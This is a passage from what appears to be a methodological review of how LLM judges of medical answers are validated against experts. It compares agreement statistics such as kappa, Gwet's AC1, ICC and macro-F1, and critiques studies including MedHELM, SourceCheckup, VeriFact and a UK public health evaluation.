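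which is the value that Yu and colleagues report for the mean of five. Empathy rose from 0.552 to 0.860 in the same way.

The gain is much smaller when experts disagree widely at the start. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI answers to invented mental health messages. Like the kidney specialists, the psychiatrists had a 90-minute calibration session and did not know which model had written each answer. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across eight criteria. It was lowest for boundaries, meaning how clearly the answer states the limits of what an AI can do.

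| Raters averaged | Accuracy, kidney disease | Boundaries, mental health |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

When specialists rate accuracy, adding a second rater improves reliability far more than adding a fifth, so a study with a fixed budget may do better to have two or three specialists grade more answers. Yu and colleagues treat a reliability of 0.75 as acceptable, but reaching it for ratings of boundaries would take 32 psychiatrists. Agreement in HealthBench falls between these two cases. If its chance-corrected agreement of 0.36 behaves like an ICC, the mean of two physicians' ratings has a reliability of about 0.53, and it would take six physicians to pass 0.75.

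The reliability of 0.902 is for the panel's average score, while a single specialist's grade has a reliability of 0.647. Even the average could be wrong, because the five specialists all came from leading hospitals and trained on the same guidelines, so they may share mistakes that averaging can't remove.

### When experts hold different standards

The formula treats differences between raters as random errors, but the differences in their boundaries scores weren't random. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Another gave 170 answers a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Interviews afterwards showed that they used different standards. The first gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The second was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

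Jafari and colleagues argue that neither averaging nor adjudication can resolve this disagreement. The average of a 4 and a 2 reflects neither psychiatrist's standard, and adjudication would require one of them to give up a defensible clinical position. The researchers add that longer calibration might only teach the experts to conform.

The disagreement on boundaries, at least, seems to come partly from a badly specified criterion. Experts would probably agree almost perfectly if separate yes/no items covered the AI reminder and the suggestion of professional help. Whether to require the reminder is a policy decision that whoever writes the rubric can make openly before grading starts.

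Other criteria are harder to repair this way. The ICC for severity of potential harm was only 0.186, and raters can't judge how much harm an answer could do from a single phrase. The psychiatrists also disagreed more on the most serious subjects. Their scores differed from their average by about 0.6 points on answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 on answers about ADHD. In the interviews, one psychiatrist described looking first for anything that could hurt someone, another considered whether the person would seek help, and the third put most weight on cultural context.

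Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement reflects clinical philosophy, not measurement error. Their evidence is strong on boundaries but weaker elsewhere, because no psychiatrist graded an answer twice and three people are too few to show how common each outlook is. Their practical advice is sound even if they are wrong about the cause. They recommend measuring agreement separately for each criterion before deciding how to combine scores. Where agreement is poor, they would keep each expert's ratings with a statement of that expert's approach, and have a person review the most disputed kinds of answer.

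## Measuring agreement between judge and experts

Researchers check an LLM judge by having it grade answers that experts have also graded and measuring how closely the grades match. The choice of measure matters because the same judge can score very well on one and very poorly on another. Experts don't fully agree with one another either, so the judge's agreement with experts should be compared with the experts' agreement among themselves.

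### Two tables with 88% agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of answers that both graders give the same grade. Suppose an expert and a judge each mark two sets of 100 answers as clear or unclear.

| | Mostly clear answers | Evenly mixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both say clear | 84 | 44 |
| Both say unclear | 4 | 44 |
| Only the expert says clear | 6 | 6 |
| Only the judge says clear | 6 | 6 |

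Raw agreement is 88% in both sets. In the first set, each grader calls 90 answers clear. Two graders who did that at random would both say "clear" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and both say "unclear" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. In the second set, chance agreement is only 50%.

Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

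Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.33 for the first set and (0.88 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.76 for the second. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large study of LLM judges, calls the gap between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation". That gap is 0.55 in the first set and 0.12 in the second.

In the first set, the judge identified four of the ten answers the expert found unclear, so the low kappa reflects a real weakness. In the second set, the judge identified 44 of 50 such answers.

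Kappa also depends on the mix of answers, which makes it hard to compare between studies. In the second set, the judge gives the right verdict on 88% of both the clear and the unclear answers. If it did as well on a set with 90 clear answers and 10 unclear ones, its kappa would fall from 0.76 to about 0.53. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results for this reason, citing a paradox that Cicchetti and Feinstein documented in 1990, in which kappa is low even though agreement is high.

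### What the other measures hide

The usual replacement is Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but uses a different estimate of chance agreement. With two possible grades, the estimate is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of answers that the two graders call clear. For the first set this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.88 − 0.18)/0.82, or 0.85. For the second set AC1 is 0.76, the same as kappa. The judge therefore has a higher AC1 on the first set, even though it missed most of the unclear answers there.

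If the expert calls 90 of 100 answers clear, a judge that calls all 100 clear has a kappa of 0. Yet its raw agreement is 90% and its AC1 is 0.89, both higher than for the judge that caught four of the ten unclear answers.

In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments on AI harms, kappa fell to 0.000 on some samples because one of the two annotators gave every item the same grade. The researchers attribute this to a known flaw in kappa and also rely on AC1 and raw agreement. That is reasonable when two careful people check material that is nearly all correct. But if a judge meant to catch rare bad answers gives every answer the same grade, a kappa of zero is right, because its grades don't distinguish the bad answers from the good ones.

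*Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each grade, so rare grades count as much as common ones. A grade's F1 is twice the number of answers that both graders gave it, divided by the total number of times the two graders used it. In the first set, F1 is 168/180 = 0.93 for "clear" and 8/20 = 0.40 for "unclear", so macro-F1 is 0.67. This average indicates a problem but doesn't show which grade is affected or whether the judge is too strict or too lenient.

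The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that the judge scores a random answer that the expert passed higher than a random answer that the expert failed, with a tie counting as half. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure strictness. A judge that gives 5 to every answer the expert passed and 4 to every answer the expert failed has a perfect AUC of 1, but it would pass them all if the pass mark were 3.

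| Measure | Mostly clear answers | Evenly mixed answers | Judge that calls everything clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 88% | 88% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| AUC | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The simplest safeguard is to publish the four counts, from which readers can calculate everything in this table. Reporting the more serious kind of error separately also helps. For models that select studies for literature reviews, *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports each model's AC1 and the number of relevant studies the model wrongly rejected. The equivalent for health answers would be the number of unsafe answers that the judge passed.

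### Scores on a scale

On a five-point scale, scores of 4 and 5 disagree less than scores of 1 and 5. *Weighted kappa* accounts for this by giving partial credit for near misses. With the common quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the gap, so a four-point gap carries sixteen times the penalty of a one-point gap. The weighted version of Gwet's coefficient is called AC2.

Quadratic weights can hide small, constant errors. Suppose an expert gives every answer a 4 and the judge gives every answer a 5. They never agree, but each pair of scores gets 15/16 of full credit, and AC2 is 0.88, while weighted kappa is 0. On a widely used scale, anything above 0.80 counts as "almost perfect" agreement.

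The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes in two main versions. The *absolute agreement* version falls if one grader is consistently stricter than the other, while the *consistency* version doesn't. A judge that scored every answer exactly one point below the expert would have a consistency ICC of 1. Both versions depend on how much the answers vary in quality. If the answers are all about equally good, the graders' small differences make up most of the variation, and the ICC is low even when no two scores are far apart.

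Any of these statistics can mislead if researchers calculate it over all criteria together. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) compared three LLM judges with a human consensus on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Overall kappa was 0.75 for Google's Gemini, 0.68 for Alibaba's Qwen and 0.56 for Moonshot's Kimi. For the seven individual criteria, such as whether the reply validated a delusion, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

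### Choosing a baseline

The most common baseline is the agreement between two experts on the same answers. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior ophthalmologist, an ophthalmology resident and an LLM judge graded 640 answers to questions about eye problems.

| Cohen's kappa | Accuracy | Empathy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and ophthalmologist | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
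| Judge and resident | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Ophthalmologist and resident | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

The judge agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other on accuracy and empathy, but not on completeness. The higher agreement doesn't necessarily make it the best grader of the three. The ophthalmologist gave lower scores than the resident on all three criteria, and a judge whose strictness lies between that of two experts can agree with each of them more than they agree with each other.

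With a larger panel, researchers usually compare the judge with the panel's average or majority. This is a steadier target than a single expert, so comparing the result with the agreement between individual experts would be unfair. So would comparing each expert with a majority that includes that expert's own vote. Researchers can avoid both problems by *leaving one expert out*. They remove each expert in turn and compare both that expert and the judge with the rest of the panel.

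A third method is to add the judge to the expert panel, or replace one of the experts with it, and check whether the panel's reliability changes. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Croxford and colleagues (2025) did both with a judge of clinical summaries and found no significant change. This test is weak if the panel is large. In the study by Yu and colleagues, adding a rater who scored at random to the five kidney specialists would lower the reliability of the average accuracy score only from 0.90 to about 0.82.

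Finding no significant difference is also poor evidence that a judge and an expert grade alike, because a small study will find no significant difference between almost any two graders. An *equivalence test* instead requires evidence that the difference is small. Researchers first choose the largest difference they would consider harmless, say 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The judge passes only if the whole confidence interval for its average difference from the experts (usually the 90% interval) lies between −0.3 and 0.3. An interval from −0.3 to 0.5 fails because it extends past 0.3, even though the difference isn't statistically significant.

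The researchers have to set the limits before seeing the results, or they could widen them until the judge passed. The Rwandan study used this kind of test to find that the best judge matched the clinicians on four of eleven criteria. But a test of averages can't detect errors that cancel out. A judge that scored half the answers a point too high and the other half a point too low would pass.

A *non-inferiority* test is the one-sided version, and requires only that the judge not be worse than an expert by more than the limit. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) used one for a jury of LLMs that checked facts in clinical summaries. The jury's agreement with the majority verdict of seven physicians had a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. This is stronger evidence than most studies provide, because a majority of seven is a fairly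 stable reference.

### What the two reviews found

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies. Thirteen of those they examined reported raw agreement between a judge and experts, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 with a median of 0.83. The lowest figure came from GPT-5.2 deciding how closely pairs of biomedical terms matched. The highest came from a jury of four models that graded multiple-choice questions based on guidelines. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies. The study with the lowest kappa had a raw agreement of 0.80, so kappa deflation does occur in practice.

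The median of 0.83 is hard to interpret because the studies used different standards for agreement. In one of them, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only about 51% of the time. Using the lower figure would have extended the review's range well below 0.66.

In Chen and colleagues' comparison of medical summaries, GPT-4 judged the same pairs as the four experts. With four experts and only three options (either summary or a tie), a judge can easily match at least one expert by chance. A judge that chose at random would do so a third of the time when all four experts agreed, two-thirds of the time when they had chosen two different options, and every time when they had chosen all three. Given how often these experts split, it would match at least one between 60% and 76% of the time overall. GPT-4 did so 83% of the time, which is only modestly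 better.

The 51% is more informative, since random choice would match the majority about 33% of the time. Each expert matched the majority of the other three about 45% of the time, which is slightly lower. GPT-4 therefore did about as well as an expert by this measure, but the experts agreed poorly with one another on this task.

The other review, by Li and colleagues, covers 49 studies and groups results by type of task. It reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for semi-structured assessments and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. The pattern is plausible, because a narrow question leaves less room for disagreement. But the ranges are less reliable than they appear, because they combine different statistics. For example, the 0.47 is an ICC from MedHELM, a set of medical benchmarks, while HealthBench's results in the same category are macro-F1 scores.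 The MedHELM figure also comes from clinical notes and answers to patients' questions, which are not obviously harder to reason about than the documents in the first group.

### An audit by task and criterion

A single study that uses several tasks avoids some of these problems. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) as judges of German clinical documents that experts at a university hospital had already graded. The researchers tried several prompts with each model and measured agreement with Gwet's coefficients, using quadratic weights for scores on a scale.

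| Task | Form of grading | Judges and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical reports | Scores from 1 to 5 | 0.62–0.87 | 0.96 |
| Summaries of nursing records | Mostly scores from 1 to 5 | 0.69–0.86 | 0.80 |
| Letters to cancer patients | Error present or absent | 0.52–0.88 | 0.89 |
| Discharge summaries | Choice between two | 0.20–0.50 | 0.78 |

Results on one task were a poor guide to results on another. The best judges did slightly better than the experts' baseline on nursing summaries, but every judge fell well short of it on discharge summaries. The discharge task had only 35 pairs of summaries, so its exact figures are uncertain.

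Agreement depended as much on the criterion as on the task. On the nursing summaries, every judge's agreement with the experts was above 0.9 for whether the text was comprehensible, organised and succinct. It ranged from 0.45 to 0.68 for accuracy and from 0.51 to 0.71 for whether the summary cited its sources properly. For thoroughness, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.92, depending on the model and prompt. When the judges chose the more complete of two discharge summaries, their agreement with the experts ranged from −0.06 to 0.39, compared with 0.51 among the experts themselves.

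Pakull and colleagues then examined what would happen if a hospital replaced its experts with a well-performing judge. For the scored tasks, they used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with example grades in the prompt. Its score differed from the experts' on 57.2% of ratings. For organisation, its AC2 on the nursing summaries was above 0.9, yet it scored those summaries an average of 0.53 points higher than the experts did. AC2 can be high despite this gap because quadratic weights deduct only a sixteenth of the credit for a one-point difference.

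Many of the errors were also systematic. On the report summaries, the judge's scores were too high by 1.31 points for succinctness and 0.66 for accuracy, and too low for thoroughness. A hospital that relied on these scores would have overestimated the accuracy of its summaries, and would not have been able to tell this from a high agreement coefficient.

On the cancer letters, the best judge at finding sections that the oncologists had marked with major or critical errors caught 90% of them. It also raised many false alarms, which gave it the lowest AC1 of any judge on that task, 0.52, so anyone choosing by AC1 would have rejected it. Whether the false alarms are tolerable depends on who has to check them.

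Pakull and colleagues also report that on the scored tasks the judges diverged from the experts most where the experts were unanimous. This is partly a result of the method, which compares the spread of the judge's scores with the spread of the experts' scores. When all the experts give a 4, a single 5 from the judge counts as a large departure. The judges' average error in points was slightly smaller on the answers where experts agreed.

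The audit covers German documents and leaves out the closed models that most health studies use as judges, so its figures may not apply to those studies. Any study with grades from both experts and an LLM judge can still use the audit's method and count how many decisions would change if the judge's grades replaced the experts'.

### MedHELM and the problem of a low baseline

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used a jury of three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. Each model scored texts from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the jury's score was the average of all nine scores. Twenty clinicians graded 56 of the texts on the same criteria, with at least two clinicians per text. The study also tried two older automatic measures that compare a text with a reference version. ROUGE-L counts overlapping words, and BERTScore compares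 meaning.

| ICC | Clinical notes (31) | Answers to patients (25) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury and clinicians | 0.305 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Clinicians with one another | 0.458 | 0.520 | 0.426 |
| BERTScore and clinicians | 0.250 | 0.668 | 0.441 |
| ROUGE-L and clinicians | 0.445 | 0.343 | 0.361 |

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury is a valid stand-in for clinician raters, because its combined ICC of 0.47 is higher than the clinicians' 0.43. The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), says that 0.47 may look modest but matches the agreement between human evaluators.

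The evidence is weaker than this suggests. With only 56 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury did better than the clinicians' baseline on answers to patients but worse on clinical notes. Because the three criteria were averaged, we can't tell whether the jury and the clinicians agreed about accuracy or only about clarity. The researchers also rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread before calculating the ICC, which removes any difference in strictness.

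BERTScore, a formula that compares a text with a reference answer, also beat the clinicians' combined baseline of 0.43, and it did better than the jury on answers to patients. If exceeding that baseline qualifies a grader to stand in for a clinician, BERTScore qualifies too.

The two headline figures also aren't quite comparable. The jury's figure compares it with the clinicians' average, while the clinicians' figure compares individual clinicians with each other. An ICC of 0.43 in this form corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27 between two clinicians. At that level, another clinician would be expected to reach an ICC of about 0.50 when compared with the average of two colleagues. On a like-for-like comparison, the jury may agree with clinicians slightly less than another clinician would, although the sample is far too small to be sure.

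In HealthBench, too, the judge agrees with physicians about as much as physicians agree with each other, which is only modestly. According to the review of 49 studies, macro-F1 is 0.57 to 0.71 between models and physicians, and 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians. Li and colleagues interpret results like these as a ceiling on performance set by legitimate disagreement among experts.

Expert disagreement limits how closely a judge can agree with experts, but that limit is much higher than the experts' agreement with one another. Suppose the MedHELM clinicians share a common view of each text and each adds independent error. A judge whose scores matched that view exactly would have an ICC of nearly 0.8 with the average of two clinicians. The jury's ICC of 0.47 is far below that. The calculation doesn't apply if the clinicians hold lasting differences of opinion, as the psychiatrists in the study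 by Jafari and colleagues did.

Low agreement among experts also makes it easy for a judge to match them for the wrong reasons. Two clinicians whose scores correlate at 0.27 share only about 7% of their variation. A judge could reach the same level of agreement by rewarding length or fluent prose, if those happened to correlate with quality in the sample. Having more experts grade each text would make such a judge easier to detect. With five clinicians per text instead of two, the reliability of their average score would rise from 0.43 to about 0.65.

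## Comparing grades on evidence support

A combined score like the MedHELM jury's can't show how well a judge checks claims against sources. Researchers who study that skill usually break an answer into claims and grade each one against a source.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, describe SourceCheckup, an early system that does this for medical answers. It has four steps:

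1. GPT-4 splits the answer into statements that can each be checked alone. A sentence that gives the rate of a disease in men and in women becomes two statements.
2. The software downloads every web page the answer cites and pairs each statement with each page. Three statements and two pages make six pairs.
3. GPT-4 reads one pair at a time and decides whether the page supports the statement.
4. A statement counts as supported if at least one page supports it. The whole answer counts as supported only if every statement does.

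Errors can occur at any step. One physician compared 330 statements that GPT-4 had taken from 72 answers with the answers themselves. All 330 were in the answers, but GPT-4 had left out six other statements.

Splitting can also produce claims that the answer never made. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) give an example in *VeriFact* from their system for checking hospital summaries against patient records. A summary listed several tests, including an ultrasound of the heart, and said they showed no heart problem and no infection around the eyes. The LLM turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound showed no eye infection, which a heart ultrasound can't detect.

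Keeping sentences whole avoids this problem, but a sentence can contain several claims with different levels of support, or no claim at all. In physician-written summaries, 19.8% of sentences made no checkable statement, mostly because they were incomplete or vague. This share fell to 0.4% when an LLM rewrote the text as single claims.

The rules for combining verdicts can magnify a judge's errors. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of irrelevant pages as support. An unsupported claim with one citation then has a 5% chance of passing, but with three citations the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Errors also accumulate when verdicts on claims are combined into a grade for the whole answer. A judge that is right on 88% of claims will grade all six claims in an answer correctly only 46% of the time. Both calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent.

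### A claim with partial support

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models clinical questions and told them to follow each claim with a word-for-word quote from a guideline. In one answer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should receive counselling about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, from 12 weeks of pregnancy, to lower her risk of preeclampsia (a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure). The guideline quote it attached covers the counselling, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start.

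The grade for this claim depends on the rule:

| Grading rule | Grade for the aspirin claim |
|---|---|
| Grade each part separately | 3 of 4 parts supported |
| Choose from several levels of support | Partially supported |
| Yes/no, and every part needs support | Not supported |
| Yes/no, and some support is enough | Supported |

Twelve weeks is a normal time to start aspirin in pregnancy, so an expert could reasonably pass the claim based on medical knowledge, but not based on the quote alone. If a judge and an expert disagree about this claim, they may be using different rules.

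The totals depend heavily on whether partial support counts. Among Claude Opus 5's claims that came with a genuine quote, 37.8% had full support and 99.7% had at least partial support. Full support was less common for long sentences, which have more parts to support. The rate was 59.3% for sentences under 25 words and 28.1% for those of 35 words or more.

### The first comparison with physicians

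Wu and colleagues tested SourceCheckup's judge, GPT-4, on 284 claim-source pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three physicians on 88.0% of them, while the physicians agreed with one another on 85.2% on average. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model performs as well as experts.

Comparing GPT-4 with a consensus gives it an advantage, but it also agreed with the individual physicians on 85%, 88% and 81% of pairs, an average of about 85%. Two physicians agreed with each other at essentially the same rate, so the conclusion also holds in this fairer comparison.

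More seriously, the physicians don't seem to have graded the pairs blind. They scored whether GPT-4's verdict was correct, which suggests they could see it. People tend to go along with a plausible verdict, which would raise both the judge's agreement with the physicians and the physicians' agreement with one another.

In a further check, physicians reviewed 110 pairs that GPT-4 had rejected and confirmed that 105 were unsupported, so false alarms were rare in that sample. The check did not measure how many unsupported claims GPT-4 had accepted, which is the more dangerous error for a patient.

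SourceCheckup also shows that unsupported claims cluster in certain answers. When GPT-4 answered questions with web search, 69.4% of its statements had support, and each answer contained about six statements. If the unsupported statements had been spread at random, about 11% of answers (0.694⁶) would have had full support, but 54.3% did. Part of the reason is that over 20% of the answers cited no source, so every statement in them lacked support.

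### Checking quotes from guidelines

The judge in *Verifiable by Construction*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had a narrower task than SourceCheckup's judge. It received only the question, one sentence from the answer and the attached quotes. Its possible ratings were "fully supported", "partially supported", "not supported" and "contradicted".

The judge graded each claim three times, and the majority verdict stood. If there was no majority, it graded the claim again until the tie broke. The prompt required the judge to choose the verdict that gave the claim less credit if it could not decide between two within a single grading.

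Two people then graded 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. Cohen's kappa was 0.86 and 0.81 between the judge and each annotator, and 0.85 between the two annotators. This agreement is very high, but both annotators were among the paper's four authors, who work in computer science and nursing. An independent clinician might have read the criteria differently.

The annotators disagreed with the judge 14 times, and each time the judge had given less credit. The rule for uncertain verdicts would tend to produce this pattern. Both annotators agreed with the judge on all 30 claims it had rated fully supported. Of the 30 it had rated partially supported, one annotator rated four as fully supported and the other rated five that way. If the same proportions held for Claude Opus 5, its strict rate would rise from 37.8% to between 46% and 48%. This estimate is rough because the sample was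 small and covered answers from many models.

Changing the judge could change the results even more. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a strict rate of 73.5% with DeepSeek as judge and 53.6% with xAI's Grok 4.3. The ranking of the best models was much more stable than the rates. DeepSeek, Grok and a third judge, GPT-5 mini, all put the same four models at the top in the same order.

A model can score low here even when the guidelines support its claims, because its quotes may leave out some of the evidence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek look for the missing evidence in the guideline sections each model had read. It found support for 316 of the 345 claims in which Claude Opus 5 had added something its quotes didn't cover. DeepSeek was in effect checking its own earlier verdicts, but software confirmed that the passages it found were in the guidelines.

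### Checking use of a patient's record

Checking a claim against a patient's record is harder than checking it against a short quote because the record can run to hundreds of notes. VeriFact retrieves up to 50 relevant facts for each claim, and then a judge, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, compares the claim with those facts. For comparison, 25 clinicians graded 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays, with three clinicians grading each statement.

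| Summaries written by an LLM | Judge and clinicians' consensus | Clinicians with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

The comparison favours the judge because Chung and colleagues measured it against the consensus and reported the best of many configurations, chosen on the same data. Agreement was lower on physician-written summaries, which contained facts that weren't in the available notes. On these summaries, the judge often confused claims that the record contradicted or only partly supported with claims that were missing from the record.

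Clinicians also agreed about errors much less often than the overall percentages suggest. On single claims from the LLM's summaries, agreement was 34.0% when at least one clinician had chosen "not supported". This appears to be an average over pairs of clinicians. If one of three clinicians dissents, only one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement is 33%. All three clinicians therefore rarely agreed that a claim was unsupported, even though the system is meant to find such claims.

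Medical students had similar trouble in Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*. The study covered 2,800 answers, from 28 AI systems that each answered the same 100 questions about hospital stays. Three students graded each answer's use of the patient's clinical note:

- "Yes" if the note supported at least one assertion.
- "No" if no assertion used the note.
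- "Refutes" if the note contradicted at least one assertion.

In one case, a woman had received antibiotics after a head injury, and her family asked whether they were necessary. According to the note, she had developed pneumonia. One system answered that the antibiotics were a precaution against infection after the injury, which contradicts the note.

Pairs of students agreed on 76.5% of these grades, but 82.6% of all grades were "yes", so they would have agreed about 70% of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance when there are more than two graders, was only 0.222. The definitions of the grades probably contributed to this low agreement. An answer with one supported assertion and one contradicted assertion fits both "yes" and "refutes". An answer could also earn a "yes" for one supported sentence among several invented ones, while SourceCheckup would have failed it.

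Soni and Demner-Fushman tested older formulas rather than LLM judges. Most of these formulas compare an answer's words or meaning with a reference text, and the study checked whether they ranked the 28 systems in the same order as the students did. For use of the note, SARI, which measures word overlap, agreed best with the students, with a Kendall's tau of 0.55 to 0.66. For whether the answer addressed the patient's question, its tau was about −0.4. Systems that stuck closely to the note's wording scored well on evidence but tended to do badly at answering the question.

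### The UK public health study

Feldman and colleagues' study is especially useful because it separates several kinds of evidence support. The answering models received a question and up to 15 passages retrieved from UK government guidance. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, marked each answer as pass or fail on four criteria. For each criterion, the judge received the question, the answer, detailed instructions, a reference answer and the single passage the question was written from.

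Two expert reviewers independently graded the same 100 answers. The table gives Cohen's kappa for the three criteria that concern the guidance, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Criterion | Reviewer 1 and reviewer 2 | Judge and reviewer 1 | Judge and reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.60 (0.43 to 0.75) | 0.64 (0.46 to 0.78) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.83) |
| Completeness | 0.76 (0.58 to 0.89) | 0.59 (0.40 to 0.73) | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
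| Factual consistency | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.65) | 0.06 (−0.13 to 0.27) | 0.17 (−0.03 to 0.37) |

On faithfulness, the judge agreed with each reviewer slightly more than the reviewers agreed with each other, so it was a reasonable substitute for a second reviewer on that criterion. On completeness, which requires all the key points, Feldman and colleagues describe the judge as within the range of human disagreement. That description is generous because both of the judge's kappas are well below 0.76, although the intervals overlap.

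The judge's agreement with the reviewers on factual consistency was barely better than chance. This criterion also covers whether the answer keeps the guidance's intended meaning. It is arguably the most important of the three, because an answer that misstates official advice can do more harm than one that adds a true but unnecessary sentence.

The failure is barely visible in the overall figures, which also include clarity, a criterion with mixed results. Across all four criteria, kappa was 0.55 between the judge and reviewer 2 and 0.56 between the two reviewers. Anyone who saw only those numbers would conclude that the judge was as good as an expert.

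The faithfulness scores also need careful reading because the answering models saw up to 15 passages but the judge saw only one. A sentence drawn correctly from another passage therefore counted as an addition, which probably helps explain why even the best model passed on only 64% of its answers. The judge and the reviewers can agree that a sentence is missing from the passage even when it appears elsewhere in the official guidance.

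### Why factual consistency was so difficult

Kappa tends to be low when nearly every answer passes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two reviewers graded the same answers and reached a kappa of 0.46.

Perhaps the judge simply passed almost everything, which would push its kappa towards zero whatever the reviewers did. The reported macro-F1 scores make this unlikely. When two graders fail the same number of answers, macro-F1 is exactly

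(1 + kappa) / 2,

and for a given kappa it is lower when they fail different numbers. The judge's kappas of 0.06 and 0.17 would give 0.53 and 0.585. The reported scores are 0.53 and 0.59. The judge therefore seems to have failed about as many answers as each reviewer, but mostly not the same ones. If so, making it stricter or more lenient would not solve the problem.

One possible cause is that the judge counted some additions as factual errors, when additions should count only against faithfulness. It would then fail answers on factual consistency that the reviewers passed. Researchers could test this by checking whether the answers that failed on factual consistency also failed on faithfulness.

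Another possibility is that the judge was poor at recognising which changes of wording matter. Suppose the guidance tells people with a stomach bug to stay at home until 48 hours after their symptoms stop, and an answer says 48 hours after they start. The wording is nearly identical, but someone who followed the answer could return to work while still infectious. An expert in public health would probably notice the change at once, whereas a judge might miss it and object to a harmless paraphrase elsewhere.

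The guideline-quote study offers some indirect evidence for this second explanation. Its three judges each classified how the same 7,049 claims went beyond their quotes. Adding up the counts for all 14 answering models gives these totals:

| Problem with the claim | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5 mini | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds something the quote doesn't contain | 2,725 | 2,925 | 3,689 |
| Makes a recommendation sound stronger or more certain | 293 | 196 | 216 |
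| Applies a recommendation to a wider group of patients | 115 | 166 | 71 |

The highest count of additions is about 1.4 times the lowest. For recommendations applied to too many patients, the highest count is 2.3 times the lowest. The judges apparently agreed more on whether something was missing from a quote than on whether a claim had changed the quote's meaning. These figures only compare the models with each other, and an expert might disagree with all three.

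### Does it help to have the source?

Much of the evidence, though not all, fits the idea that judges do well when they have the source in front of them and poorly when they must decide what is medically established. The judges in SourceCheckup, VeriFact and the guideline-quote study all had a source and mostly agreed well with people. GPT-4 was also a much better grader when given a reference solution in the early mathematics experiment by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues.

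The public health study contradicts the simple version of this claim. Its judge had the relevant passage and a reference answer for every criterion but still failed on factual consistency. The low kappas therefore can't show how judges perform without a source.

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. Three LLM judges graded outputs about rare diseases twice, first without information about the citations and then with the results of a citation audit. The researchers compared the judges' average scores with those of two clinicians on 72 outputs. The correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.39 for temporal precision (whether an output gave specific ages and milestones). It also rose for safety and whether the advice was actionable, but stayed at about 0.12 for completeness.

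The audit helped only a little. The judges' correlations with the clinicians ranged from 0.12 to 0.39 across the criteria, and the researchers conclude that LLM judges can't replace clinicians for final validation. The test is also limited because the results of a citation audit are not the same as the source text.

The completeness result is very different from the one in the public health study, where the judge's kappas were 0.57 and 0.59. The statistics and tasks differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But the public health judge had a passage and a reference answer that showed what a complete answer should contain. A judge without them has to infer what a clinician would want to include.

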